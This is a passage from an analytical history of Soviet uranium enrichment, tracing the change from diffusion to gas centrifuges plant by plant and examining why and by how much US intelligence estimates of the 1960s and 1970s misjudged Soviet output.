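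Soviets did most of the work of turning the prototype into a factory product. According to a CIA report on the German scientists, the Soviet authorities took all the Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off classified work in the fall of 1952, within a year of the proposal for the short rotor. The CIA thought some scientists at other sites had stayed on classified projects, and Steenbeck was one of the last to remain in the country. But the Soviet government did not order the pilot plant until October 1955, and nearly all the other Germans had gone home by the end of that year.

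### Making them by the hundred thousand

A centrifuge with a short rotor does very little separative work. Podvig puts the capacity of the pilot plant at 1,500 SWU a year from about 2,400 machines, or roughly 0.6 SWU each. Krass's hypothetical 1.5 m rotor would do 15.2 SWU a year. At 0.3 percent tails, the pilot plant could have made about 8 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. It was meant to test how reliably the machines and their instruments worked.

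The Soviet Union needed hundreds of thousands of centrifuges to match a diffusion plant. Bukharin reports that this suited Soviet industry, which was best at producing relatively simple, reliable items in large volumes. A design bureau in Leningrad (now St. Petersburg) developed the first six generations of centrifuges, and factories in Vladimir, Kovrov and Nizhny Novgorod made centrifuges. According to one Russian account that Podvig uses, the first full-scale plant had 700,000 of them. Installing that many over three years would have required installing more than 600 a day.

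Engineers also stacked the machines in several layers, which later let them fit very large numbers into the halls of former diffusion plants. Podvig estimates that two such buildings at Novouralsk, each with about 60,000 square meters of floor, reached more than 2 million SWU a year after conversion. As diffusion plants, they had started at about 0.1 million and 0.01 million SWU a year.

The 1952 design led to eight generations of subcritical machines. Designers adjusted the rotor's proportions and spun it faster, which required stronger materials. Podvig's figures imply about 0.6 SWU a year for a second-generation machine, 1 for the third generation and 1.4 for the fourth. The fifth generation replaced much of the diffusion equipment, although operators dealt with many failures in 1972. Plants began installing the sixth generation around 1984.

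### Plant by plant

The table follows Podvig's dates and estimates. The capacities include both methods unless the entry says otherwise.

| Plant | Diffusion begins | Centrifuges begin | Estimated capacity, million SWU a year | Diffusion ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | November 1949 | 1957 (pilot), 1964–66 (full scale) | 1.8 in 1962, almost all diffusion; 6.2 in 1971, of which centrifuges 4.88; 9.5 in 1979; 11.9 in 1993 | Dismantling from 1973, end date unclear |
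| Zelenogorsk | October 1962 | June 1964 | 3 in 1970, of which centrifuges about 1; 6.2 in 1983; 7 in 1993 | 1990 |
| Seversk | July 1953 | From 1973 | 1.3 in 1961, all diffusion; 3.5 in 1982, mostly centrifuges; 3.4 in 1993 | By 1993 |
| Angarsk | October 1957 | 1990 | 1.3 in 1963 and 2.6 in 1970, all diffusion; 2 in 1993, all centrifuges | By 1993 |

Novouralsk changed to centrifuges first and fastest. The first full-scale centrifuge plant there had a capacity of 0.72 million SWU a year, which raised the site's total by about 40 percent. In 1966 and 1967 the operators shut down three of the four remaining diffusion plants, and from 1967 they installed centrifuges in old diffusion buildings and then in new buildings. By 1971 centrifuges provided 4.88 million SWU a year, almost 80 percent of the site's capacity. The last diffusion plant, D-5, provided another 1.3 million.

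Western Europe was at a much earlier stage. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, West Germany set up a company in 1964 to develop a centrifuge for industrial use. British, Dutch and West German partners founded Urenco, their joint enrichment business, in 1971.

The date diffusion ended at Novouralsk is uncertain. Podvig reports that workers began to dismantle the D-5 diffusion plant in 1973 and that centrifuges replaced it, but also that modernization of the plant continued until 1987. Both could be true if the operators converted some parts of the plant and kept others running.

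The Soviet Union built diffusion and centrifuge plants at Zelenogorsk at the same time. The first centrifuges started in June 1964, less than two years after the first diffusion machines and a month before the US estimate. They were in a building formally named the "chemical purification plant." The diffusion buildings and the centrifuge building all reached full capacity in 1970. The operators did not begin to replace the diffusion equipment until 1976, and one diffusion building kept working until 1990.

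Seversk ran on diffusion alone until 1973. The operators had probably converted two of its buildings to centrifuges by 1976 and a third by 1982, which raised its capacity from 1.3 million to about 3.5 million SWU a year.

Angarsk was the last plant to change to centrifuges, apparently because it lies in an earthquake zone and engineers worried about running them there. In the meantime, the operators almost doubled its diffusion capacity by replacing or upgrading older machines. Engineers solved the earthquake problem in the late 1980s, and the plant installed its first centrifuges in 1990. The Soviet Union had stopped making HEU two years earlier, so centrifuges at Angarsk contributed nothing to Soviet weapons material.

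Much of the new capacity elsewhere didn't go to weapons either. Bukharin writes that the need for new HEU began to decline in the mid-1960s while centrifuges kept adding capacity. In 1968 the Soviet government offered to enrich uranium for foreign customers. It signed a contract with France in 1971, and Novouralsk made the first delivery two years later.

### Two sets of dates

Podvig and Bukharin disagree about when the first full-scale plant at Novouralsk started. Podvig says it started in three phases from 1964 to 1966. Bukharin also describes three phases but dates them between 1962 and 1964, after a government decision of August 22, 1960. They are almost certainly describing the same plant. In his article on secrecy, Bukharin adds that the plant was fully operational by 1964.

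Bukharin relies on a 1999 article in the Novouralsk plant's own newsletter, which could still have the dates wrong, and Podvig relies on a Russian book from 2009. Podvig cites Bukharin's work, so he presumably knew the earlier dates, but he doesn't explain why he prefers the later ones. The dates in the two sources may also refer to different events, such as the first machines turning and the completion of a phase. On this evidence, it is safer to say that the plant started between 1962 and 1964 than to choose one year.

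The disagreement hardly affects the total amount of enrichment. Starting a plant of 0.72 million SWU a year two years earlier would have added about 1.4 million SWU, less than half a percent of the roughly 400 million that Podvig estimates for the whole Soviet program through 1987. The dates matter more for judging the US estimate of July 1964, which missed a complete industrial plant if Bukharin's dates are right. If Podvig's are right, it missed the pilot plant, the machines that had just started at Zelenogorsk and at most the first part of the plant at Novouralsk.

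Podvig and Bukharin differ on when fifth-generation centrifuges were deployed, and this difference could have a larger effect on the total. Podvig assumes that Novouralsk began installing them in 1967 and that they provided most of its capacity by 1971. Bukharin says they were deployed "on a massive scale" between 1971 and 1975. If Novouralsk's growth from 0.72 million to 4.88 million SWU a year came four years later than Podvig assumes, the plant would have done about 17 million SWU less, or 4 percent of the Soviet total.

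Podvig supports his dates with the reports of failures in 1972. These show that the machines were running by then, but machines installed in 1971 could also have failed in 1972. Podvig's and Bukharin's accounts may be partly compatible, since Bukharin describes the modernization of all four sites and does not rule out an earlier start at Novouralsk.

### How Podvig reconstructs the capacities

The Soviet Union never published its plants' annual capacity. Podvig works mainly from Russian histories of the nuclear industry, which give opening dates, machine types and statements about how much a plant's output grew. He converts the statements about growth into SWU, starting from one of the few absolute figures, the output of the first diffusion plant at Novouralsk.

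That plant initially made 0.178 kg a day of uranium enriched to 75 percent, or about 65 kg a year. With natural feed and 0.3 percent tails, the formula for separative work gives 159 SWU per kilogram at that enrichment, or about 10,300 SWU a year for the plant. This agrees with the 0.01 million SWU a year that Podvig uses.

One Russian account puts the output of Novouralsk after D-5 was complete at 100 times that of the first plant in 1950. Podvig combines this ratio with data on the productivity of individual diffusion machines to estimate 0.9 million SWU a year for the end of 1957. Upgrades doubled the capacity to 1.8 million by 1962. The first full-scale centrifuge plant added 40 percent, or 0.72 million.

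Any error early in this chain carries through to the final estimate. If the capacity in 1957 was really 1 million SWU a year, the same two steps would give 800,000 for the centrifuge plant. Podvig therefore checks the result against the number of machines, using figures that don't come from the chain of ratios. At about 1 SWU a year each, 700,000 centrifuges would provide 700,000 SWU. This assumes that all the machines belonged to the third generation, whereas Bukharin reports a mixture of the second and third. If half were second-generation machines at 0.6 SWU, the plant's capacity would have been only about 560,000 SWU a year, roughly a fifth less than Podvig's figure.

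For the other sites, Podvig often had to reason by analogy. He assumes, for example, that each diffusion building at Zelenogorsk had the same capacity as D-5 when it opened, because the machines were probably similar to those in use elsewhere at the time. This is reasonable, but a mistake about one type of machine would affect the estimates for several plants instead of averaging out.

Podvig estimates the uncertainty in the cumulative total at about 5 percent, or 20 million SWU, in either direction, and attributes most of it to uncertain modernization dates. Comparisons with Bukharin's figures suggest that this range is too narrow. Podvig's capacities for 1993 add up to about 24 million SWU a year, while Bukharin reports about 20 million for both the late 1980s and the early 2000s. If Podvig's figures for the 1980s are too high by a similar proportion, the error for that decade alone would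 be larger than his 20 million SWU margin.

Other evidence supports the total of 1,250 tons that Podvig calculates. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, said that 500 tons of HEU was around 40 percent of the country's reserves, which implies about the same amount. But Podvig warns that the two totals may not cover the same material.

Even an accurate total is little help in working out when capacity was added. Bukharin (1996), in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia*, made a much cruder estimate than Podvig's. He assumed that capacity grew linearly from zero in 1950 to 8.3 million SWU a year in 1962, and then linearly to 20 million in 1991. His total is about 416 million SWU through 1988, close to Podvig's 400 million through 1987. But the sites in Podvig's reconstruction had a combined capacity of only about 4.4 million SWU a year in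 1962, little more than half of Bukharin's figure. Podvig's reconstruction is better for the early years because he builds it from the histories of particular plants, though its order of events is more certain than its capacity for any single year.

### A changing mixture

Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 percent of all Soviet separative work up to 1988, which leaves about 120 million of the 400 million SWU for diffusion. The 70 percent is an average over nearly four decades, and the share was lower in the early centrifuge years. Even in 1971, when Novouralsk had largely changed over, more than half of the country's capacity was still diffusion. The figures for the other three sites in the table below are for 1970, the nearest year for which Podvig gives them.

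| Plant | Diffusion, million SWU a year | Centrifuges, million SWU a year | Centrifuge share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | 1.3 | 4.88 | 79 percent |
| Zelenogorsk | 1.95 | 1.0 | 34 percent |
| Seversk | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Angarsk | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.15 | 5.88 | 45 percent |

Diffusion capacity grew after the first centrifuge plants opened. In 1963 Novouralsk, Seversk and Angarsk together had about 4.4 million SWU a year of diffusion capacity, and Zelenogorsk had only just begun. By 1970 the total was over 7 million, despite the closures at Novouralsk. Part of this growth came from better machines, so electricity use may not have risen as fast. Centrifuges made up roughly 80 percent of total capacity by about 1983, when Angarsk still depended entirely on diffusion.

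Both methods could also have enriched the same kilogram of uranium. Bukharin describes the four sites as one integrated complex. Angarsk made only low-enriched uranium, which presumably went to the other sites for further enrichment. Diffusion machines in Siberia could therefore have done some of the separative work for HEU that came from a centrifuge cascade at Novouralsk.

According to Bukharin, the end of diffusion cut the electricity used for enrichment by an order of magnitude, while capacity rose by a factor of two to three. Electricity per SWU therefore fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 30 over the whole transition. During the transition, the average depended on how much of the enrichment each method did that year, and it differed from site to site. Even an analyst who had learned about the centrifuges in 1964 would have needed a separate figure for each plant, and would have had to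 keep revising it as centrifuges replaced diffusion.

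## Why did US intelligence miss the change?

In their 1964 estimate, NIE 11-2-64, the US agencies inferred from the size of the Soviet diffusion complex that significant production "by the ultracentrifuge and other methods is unlikely." (Ultracentrifuge was a common name for the gas centrifuge.) Bukharin, who quotes the estimate, omits part of this sentence, so the agencies may have given another reason. He dates the estimate to July 16, while the catalogue entry for CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1964) has June 4. On either date, the pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk had been running for about seven years.

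### The argument from size

The quoted words fit two arguments for why a large diffusion complex could suggest that a country had no centrifuges. A country with a cheaper method would have little reason to keep building diffusion plants, and one whose diffusion plants met its needs would have little reason to develop another method.

American engineers also doubted that centrifuges could produce uranium on anything like the Soviet scale. A few months before the estimate, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), who worked for Union Carbide at the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, assessed the centrifuge in *Nth Power Evaluation* for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program. "Nth power" was the officials' term for the next country to acquire nuclear weapons. The three considered centrifuge plants making 50 kg and 500 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, and thought nobody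 would use centrifuges to make much more than 500 kg. A 500 kg plant would have added only about 1 percent to Soviet production, which the forecast in *The Soviet Nuclear Program* implies was almost 42,000 kg a year.

Levin and his colleagues included Zippe's original machine only for comparison, because they did not think it feasible even for 50 kg a year. Their layout for such a plant has 19,800 centrifuges. The enrichment levels given with the layout imply that each machine would do about a third of an SWU a year, which is within a factor of two of the roughly 0.6 SWU in the Soviet pilot plant. But they did not foresee how many centrifuges a country might build. A plant of nearly 20,000 seemed impractical to them, whereas the first full-scale Soviet plant had about 700,000, many of them improved models. They were, however, judging what a newcomer could manage, rather than an experienced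 country like the Soviet Union.

These doubts make the 1964 judgment understandable, but the size of the diffusion complex was poor evidence against centrifuges. Analysts should have expected a large complex whether or not the Soviet Union also had centrifuges. The diffusion plants at Novouralsk, Seversk and Angarsk had all opened by 1957, before anyone could know how well centrifuges would perform in large numbers. Having paid for those plants, the Soviet Union had good reason to keep them running while factories made centrifuges. At Zelenogorsk it was installing both kinds of equipment at once.

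The argument that the Soviet Union would not add centrifuges because it already had enough HEU was no stronger. Soviet enrichment capacity kept growing after the military need for new HEU began to decline.

Analysts had also partly assumed the size of the diffusion complex. They had measured the power reaching each site and studied the buildings from above, and attributed both to diffusion. They would have counted any centrifuges at a known site as diffusion equipment, which would have made the diffusion complex look slightly larger and the argument against centrifuges slightly stronger.

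### Buildings and power lines

US intelligence could photograph the Soviet enrichment plants from above, but Bukharin concludes that Soviet secrecy was very effective at hiding what happened inside them. His article includes a satellite photograph of Zelenogorsk taken on May 26, 1970, when centrifuges had been running there for almost six years.

Some centrifuges were also partly hidden. The centrifuge building at Zelenogorsk was formally called the "chemical purification plant," and the operators at Novouralsk put centrifuges into old diffusion halls. The name might have misled someone reading a stolen document, but it did not change what photographs showed. The old halls hid centrifuges better because interpreters had already identified them as diffusion buildings. But the operators at Novouralsk began converting them only in 1967, so this helps explain why the agencies' mistake lasted,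 not why they made it in 1964. The operators may also have reused the halls to save money rather than to hide the centrifuges, since the halls already had power and cooling.

The centrifuge factories were probably just as hard to recognize. Bukharin is unsure whether the CIA knew in the 1960s about several sites that designed or made non-nuclear parts for warheads, because they did not look distinctive. Some of these sites were in Nizhny Novgorod, which also had one of the centrifuge factories.

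Even a new centrifuge plant needed very little extra electricity. The table shows the steady load that the first full-scale plant at Novouralsk, which had a capacity of 0.72 million SWU a year, would have added at different values for electricity use per SWU.

| Electricity per SWU | Added load |
|---|---|
| 100 kWh | 8 megawatts |
| 300 kWh | 25 megawatts |
| 1,900 kWh | 156 megawatts |
| 2,400 kWh (diffusion) | 197 megawatts |

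In 1959, Charles Reeves estimated the electricity supply to Novouralsk with a margin of error of 150 megawatts in either direction. At 100 to 300 kWh per SWU, the whole centrifuge plant's power use would have fallen within that margin.

The value of 1,900 kWh comes from the American study, in which Levin and colleagues put the power needed for a 500 kg plant at 2.9 to 21 megawatts, depending on the machine. At 0.3 percent tails, that is about 260 to 1,900 kWh per SWU, and more if the plant left more uranium-235 in the tails. At the top of that range, centrifuges would have saved little electricity over diffusion, so anyone who thought Soviet machines were that inefficient would have seen little reason for the Soviet Union to change over. Even with such machines, the new plant would have added a load only about as large as Reeves's margin of error.

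Analysts might have had a better chance of noticing a fall in electricity demand when Novouralsk shut down most of its remaining diffusion plants in 1966 and 1967. But a fall would not have pointed clearly to centrifuges, because it could also have meant that the Soviet Union needed less HEU, as it did. Bukharin does not report whether the agencies noticed one.

### The shortage of witnesses

Much of what the United States knew about the inside of Soviet diffusion plants came from people, mainly defectors and returning German scientists. It had fewer witnesses to the centrifuge work, and they left before large-scale production began.

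One of the first was a returned prisoner of war named Kaiblinger, who may have been a skilled machinist. He had worked, apparently in the late 1940s, at an institute on the Black Sea where German scientists were developing a centrifuge. The CIA's June 1955 report on his interview is among the declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Kaiblinger supplied a diagram of a centrifuge and named Zippe as one of the scientists. But he had seen little progress, and he repeated a German colleague's opinion that nobody could really expect the method to work on an industrial scale.

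Zippe was a much better source. The AEC brought him to Washington in early 1957, and he gave a full briefing on how the short centrifuge worked. But the pilot plant at Novouralsk started only that year, and his knowledge was probably out of date because foreign scientists had to wait two years before they could go home. He had no way of knowing how many centrifuges the Soviet Union would build.

According to Sinev, a Soviet designer quoted by Bukharin, the managers of the Soviet atomic program decided not to object to Zippe's Western patents because a protest would have revealed their work on a new enrichment method. They preferred to let the West think that the Soviet Union still depended on inefficient diffusion. Another participant complained that the secrecy rules, which prevented the Soviet Union from patenting the centrifuge abroad, had done enormous damage to morale and the economy.

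Sinev and his colleague were looking back in the 1990s and had a grievance about credit for the invention. Still, the decision they describe, not to protest, made sense for a government that wanted to hide its plans. Zippe had already explained the design to the Americans, but a protest would have shown how important it had become to the Soviet program. It is unknown whether any American analyst drew a conclusion from the lack of a protest.

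After the Germans left, strict security made it hard to find new informants. Residents of closed cities such as Novouralsk signed nondisclosure agreements, censors read their mail, and the authorities banned personal phone calls to the outside. Until 1957 residents could not leave even for a day without permission. The KGB also caught several people who passed or tried to pass information to the West. Its annual report for 1967 records one such case, that of a technician from an especially important installation of the ministry that ran the nuclear program.

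These rules hid production figures better than they hid the choice of technology. A former chief engineer of a Soviet plutonium plant recalled that only the director knew the production plans. But anyone who maintained the machines at Novouralsk knew that they were centrifuges. One informant in the centrifuge building could have corrected the US estimate without knowing how much uranium the plant made. Bukharin attributes the large gaps in US knowledge to the lack of reliable sources on the ground, and the missed change to centrifuges fits that explanation well.

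Foreign purchases were not much help either. In the early 1950s, Soviet orders for nickel mesh had alerted the CIA to the construction of diffusion plants. But Levin and his colleagues thought an advanced industrial country could get everything it needed for centrifuges at home without arousing much suspicion. They also listed items that could reveal a centrifuge plant if a country bought or made them in large quantities, but such evidence is far easier to collect in an open economy than in the Soviet one.

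### Warnings about other countries

US officials took the centrifuge seriously, but mainly as a way for other countries to get the bomb. From 1958 to 1960, Zippe reproduced his Soviet work at the University of Virginia for the AEC. Union Carbide then developed the design further. A team of no more than 15 people had a working cascade within 15 months, according to research by R. Scott Kemp that the National Security Archive summarizes.

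In February 1960 Union Carbide analysts advised the AEC that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small, secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons. They thought a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden could have one producing HEU in about five years, while a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and outside help. The plant would fit in a modest building. It would need about 3 megawatts, according to a document released by the National Security Archive (2022), or 4 megawatts in the archive's earlier summary. A diffusion plant would need hundreds or even thousands of megawatts.

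In the same study, Union Carbide's analysts saw no sign that anyone had successfully run "even two interconnected centrifuges." By then the Soviet pilot plant, with about 2,400 machines, had been operating for at least two years.

That month the AEC briefed officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015). The AEC's research director told them that about 20 countries could build a plant making 500 kg of HEU a year. So the CIA knew about the technology four years before the estimate. American officials also knew about Steenbeck. In July 1960 the leader of the Dutch centrifuge program described him to a visiting US team as the "brains" of the Soviet project.

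In August 1960 John McCone, who was then chairman of the AEC and by 1964 was director of the CIA, briefed a congressional committee on the dangers of the centrifuge. Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret it could be if the Russians already knew about it. McCone thought this was a fair question, but he told the committee that it "isn't the Soviets we're worried about" and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina instead.

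His priorities made sense if the concern was the spread of nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union already had them. But centrifuges could also let an existing nuclear power make far more HEU with the same electricity, a possibility that received much less attention. A 1964 review of foreign centrifuge programs by Levin and his colleagues covered only non-Communist countries.

The AEC sent the Union Carbide study to the White House on July 16, 1964, the date Bukharin gives for the intelligence estimate. An official could have read both without seeing a contradiction. The study was about plants that would cover less than an acre and supply a few weapons, while the agencies had ruled out only "significant" production in a country that already made tons of HEU.

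Some American work had suggested that large centrifuge plants were feasible. Around 1960, General Electric found that within five years the United States could build a centrifuge plant that would compete with the AEC's existing prices for enriched uranium. In December 1959, C. L. Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, expected that the Dutch and the West Germans would eventually be able to mass-produce uranium-235 with centrifuges. It would have been reasonable to expect the same of the Soviet Union, where scientists had first developed the short centrifuge.

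In a letter to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) described a proposal for inspecting enrichment plants that the US delegation had made at a disarmament conference in June 1964. Inspectors would stay outside the process buildings of declared plants, measure the electricity and uranium going in, and take account of the declared product and tails. For centrifuge plants, the commission suggested continuous sampling of the feed, product and tails and did not mention electricity. Such sampling can work for any type of machine, but it requires access to the plant, which US intelligence did not have.

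Secrecy in the United States may have made the mistake more likely. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held security clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for diffusion, according to an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report that Burr cites. These numbers don't show whether the people who wrote the Soviet estimates were among the 495. The United States also had little experience operating centrifuges. In November 1965 the AEC reported progress with an experimental cascade of 35 machines, which would have made a plant with 700,000 hard to imagine.

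### How long the mistake lasted

Little seems to have changed by September 1969. NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* describes a Top Secret document from that month that mentions Soviet experiments with centrifuges, but only as speculation. The pilot plant had been running for twelve years by then. The archive's description does not name the agency that wrote the document, but if it was American, US intelligence had missed industrial-scale centrifuge production for at least five years.

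Soviet enrichment for foreign customers provided a new clue in the 1970s. In May 1977 Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that two-thirds of the uranium fueling Western European nuclear power plants passed through Soviet enrichment plants, according to NZPA's *Soviets' $200M nuclear business*. The CIA handbook *Nuclear Energy* (August 1977) estimated that the Soviet Union had set aside about 3 million SWU a year for Western customers. The Soviet Union held contracts for 38 million SWU in all, some running to 1990.

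Diffusion plants using 2,400 kWh per SWU would need about 820 megawatts around the clock to supply 3 million SWU a year, nearly as much as the whole of Novouralsk drew in 1959. Centrifuges using 200 kWh per SWU would need about 70 megawatts. Spare diffusion capacity was enough to explain why the Soviet Union would commit so much electricity to exports. It had about 7 million SWU a year of it in 1970, and its military no longer needed as much new HEU. Exports on this scale were a reason to look for centrifuges, but not proof that the Soviet Union had them.

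The 1977 handbook gives no sign that the CIA had reached that conclusion. It lists the Soviet Union among the countries with diffusion plants and states that the only centrifuge plants in commercial operation belonged to Urenco in Western Europe. By then, centrifuges supplied most of the capacity at Novouralsk. However, the handbook is weak evidence of what the CIA knew, because the public could buy it and it may omit classified information. The word "commercial" may also have been meant to exclude Soviet plants, although the Soviet Union was selling enrichment to Western power companies.

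Sinev wrote in 1991 that the Soviet Union had concealed its industrial use of centrifuges for more than 30 years. He was probably counting from the pilot plant of 1957, since the first full-scale plant had not yet started in 1961. His figure also covers how long the Soviet authorities officially kept this secret, and foreign agencies could have discovered it sooner.

By April 1991 the information was available in the nuclear trade press. *Conversion and enrichment in the Soviet Union* (1991) reported that centrifuges were in industrial use by the early 1960s. All four Soviet enrichment plants had them by 1991, and diffusion provided less than 5 percent of total output. But none of these documents shows when US agencies accepted that the Soviet Union was using centrifuges on an industrial scale. If the 1969 document reflects the American view, they could have accepted it at any time in the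 next two decades.

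## How large was the error, and in which direction?

US analysts underestimated Soviet enrichment because they missed the change to centrifuges. But Soviet diffusion plants probably used more electricity per SWU than American ones, so an analyst who assumed American efficiency would have overestimated their output. An estimate based on electricity was more likely to be too high in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union had almost no centrifuges, and more likely to be too low by the 1970s.

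### Less efficient diffusion plants

With the correction that Lowenhaupt reports from the U-2 photographs, the load at Novouralsk in 1959 was about 910 megawatts, or 8.0 billion kWh a year. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, the value for a late American plant, this much electricity is enough for 3.3 million SWU a year.

Podvig estimates that Novouralsk's capacity was far lower, at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about 1.2 million in mid-1959. The table shows the electricity use per SWU that each capacity implies, and how far an analyst using the American value would have overestimated the plant's output.

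| Actual capacity, SWU a year | Implied kWh per SWU | Overestimate at 2,400 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million (end of 1957) | 8,900 | 3.7 times |
| 1.2 million (mid-1959, by straight line) | 6,600 | 2.8 times |
| 1.8 million (1962) | 4,400 | 1.8 times |

Some of the electricity went to the town, workshops and cooling pumps. If they used a fifth of it, dividing the rest by 2,400 kWh per SWU would still give 2.7 million SWU, or 2.2 times the capacity for 1959. These other uses would have had to take about 580 megawatts to explain the whole difference. That is more than twice the capacity of the Mid-Urals power station and far too much for a closed town.

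The estimate of the load may also be too high. The equipment visible outside the buildings shows how much power a plant can take, not how much it used, and Soviet engineers may have left room for the upgrades that began in 1958.

Podvig's capacities could be too low as well. According to a Russian statement, Novouralsk's output had grown 100-fold since 1950. Podvig takes output to mean separative work, but it could mean kilograms of product. The first plant made about 65 kg a year at 75 percent enrichment, so making 100 times as much at 90 percent would have taken about 1.25 million SWU a year. The American value would still be 2.7 times as high.

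If neither the load figure nor the capacity figure is badly wrong, Soviet machines were much worse than American ones. If their compressors were equally good, using 6,600 kWh per SWU instead of the American 2,400 would mean that Soviet barriers achieved only about 60 percent of the American separation gain. That gap is large enough that the true Soviet figure may well be closer to 4,400 kWh per SWU.

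Data from the plant near Tomsk suggest a smaller gap. Lowenhaupt's comparison with Oak Ridge implies that the plant drew about 330 megawatts in August 1957, when four diffusion buildings were operating. Podvig estimates that all six buildings together had a capacity of 1.3 million SWU a year in 1961. If the buildings were equal in size, four would have had 0.87 million, which implies 3,300 kWh per SWU. If the plant's capacity instead grew in a straight line from 1953, it had only 0.67 million by August 1957, which implies 4,300 kWh per SWU. An analyst using the American value for electricity per SWU would therefore have overestimated Tomsk's capacity by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. The load estimate is a weak point because it assumes that power use rose in proportion to the size of the plant.

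Evidence from both sites indicates that assuming American efficiency would have made the estimates for the late 1950s too high, probably by a factor of about two.

### Centrifuges counted as diffusion machines

By 1971 Novouralsk had 4.88 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity and 1.3 million of diffusion capacity, all of it in the D-5 plant. Suppose that diffusion used 2,400 kWh per SWU and centrifuges used 100. A year at full output would take

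1.3 million × 2,400 + 4.88 million × 100 = 3.6 billion kWh

An analyst who attributed all of this electricity to diffusion would divide it by 2,400 kWh per SWU and get 1.5 million SWU. The true output was 6.2 million SWU, about four times as much. The centrifuges did almost 80 percent of the enrichment but used less than 14 percent of the electricity.

These values are assumptions. The next table shows the results for other values when the analyst still assumes 2,400 kWh per SWU for all the electricity.

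| D-5, actual kWh per SWU | Centrifuges, actual kWh per SWU | Load, megawatts | Estimated output, million SWU | Actual output divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 50 | 384 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 2,400 | 100 | 412 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 2,400 | 300 | 523 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 709 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 4,400 | 300 | 820 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 6,600 | 300 | 1,147 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The estimate is too low in every row, but the error is smaller where D-5 is less efficient because the analyst's two mistakes partly cancel out. Counting centrifuges as diffusion machines lowers the estimate, and assuming American efficiency for D-5 raises it. Correcting only the diffusion figure would therefore make the estimate even lower and less accurate. If D-5 used 4,400 kWh per SWU, an analyst who knew this but missed the centrifuges would estimate 1.4 million SWU instead of 2.6 million.

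Electricity use could also have misled an analyst about the trend. In every row but the last, Novouralsk draws less power than the 910 megawatts it drew in 1959. Assuming 2,400 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 100 for centrifuges, its estimated output would have fallen from 3.3 million SWU in 1959 to 1.5 million in 1971, while on Podvig's figures its actual output rose about fivefold.

The date when the centrifuges arrived matters more than their exact electricity use. If Bukharin's later dates for the fifth-generation machines are right, and only the first centrifuge plant and D-5 were operating in 1971, actual output was about 2.0 million SWU. The same calculation would then give 1.3 million, too low by a factor of only 1.5.

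The error was largest at Novouralsk. Across all four sites in 1970 and 1971, Podvig's capacity figures add up to 7.15 million SWU a year from diffusion and 5.88 million from centrifuges. If diffusion used 2,400 kWh per SWU and centrifuges used 100, an analyst who attributed all the electricity to diffusion would have estimated 7.4 million SWU a year, missing 43 percent of the 13 million total. By about 1983, when centrifuges made up roughly 80 percent of capacity, the national estimate would have been too low by a factor of about four.

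### Combining the uncertainties

An estimate of output depends on both power and efficiency. Because the analyst divides one by the other, proportional errors are easier to combine than absolute ones. If the analyst knows the power to within a factor a and the efficiency to within a factor b, and the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the output is a factor of

exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

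If a is 1.1 and b is 2.5, their logarithms are 0.095 and 0.916, and the square root of the sum of the squares is 0.921. That gives a combined factor of 2.51, almost the same as for efficiency alone. If both errors were as large as possible and in the same direction, the factors would multiply to 2.75.

Better measurements of power therefore help very little when efficiency is the main uncertainty. Reducing the uncertainty in power from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.1 lowers the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 2.7 to 2.5. Then reducing the uncertainty in efficiency from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5 lowers the combined uncertainty to a factor of 1.5.

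When independent quantities are added or subtracted, the absolute error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For American HEU, *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986) combines an uncertainty of 18 tons in the total with one of 13 tons in a correction for reused tails to get 22 tons. Podvig combines 110 tons for uncertain separative work with 40 tons for the tails assay to get his margin of about 120 tons.

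The rule works only if the errors are independent and the underlying model is correct. An analyst who wrongly assumed American efficiency at one Soviet plant would probably assume it at the others, every year, so adding up plants and years would not average out the mistake. Counting centrifuges as diffusion machines is a worse problem, because the true value can fall outside any range the analyst has considered. A factor of 2.5 either way turns the 1971 estimate of 1.5 million SWU for Novouralsk into a range of 0.6 million to 3.8 million, well short of 6.2 million.

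### The figures of 1961

The US figures summarized in *The Soviet Nuclear Program* were 76 tons of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961 and a forecast of about 285 tons by mid-1966. Podvig doesn't give cumulative totals for those dates, but they can be calculated from his figures for enrichment capacity.

The calculation below assumes that capacity changed linearly between the dates he gives and that the plants ran at full capacity. Where he gives only a year, it uses the middle of that year. At Novouralsk, the early plants would have produced about 1.9 million SWU by the end of 1957, most of it after 1954. Capacity then grows from 0.9 million to 1.6 million SWU a year by mid-1961, which adds 4.4 million SWU (3.5 years at an average of 1.25 million). Capacity at the Tomsk plant at Seversk grows from zero in July 1953 to 1.3 million SWU a year in mid-1961, which adds 5.2 million SWU (eight years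 at an average of 0.65 million).

| Site | Million SWU by mid-1961 | Million SWU, mid-1961 to mid-1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| Seversk | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Angarsk | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Zelenogorsk | 0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 13.1 | 25.1 |
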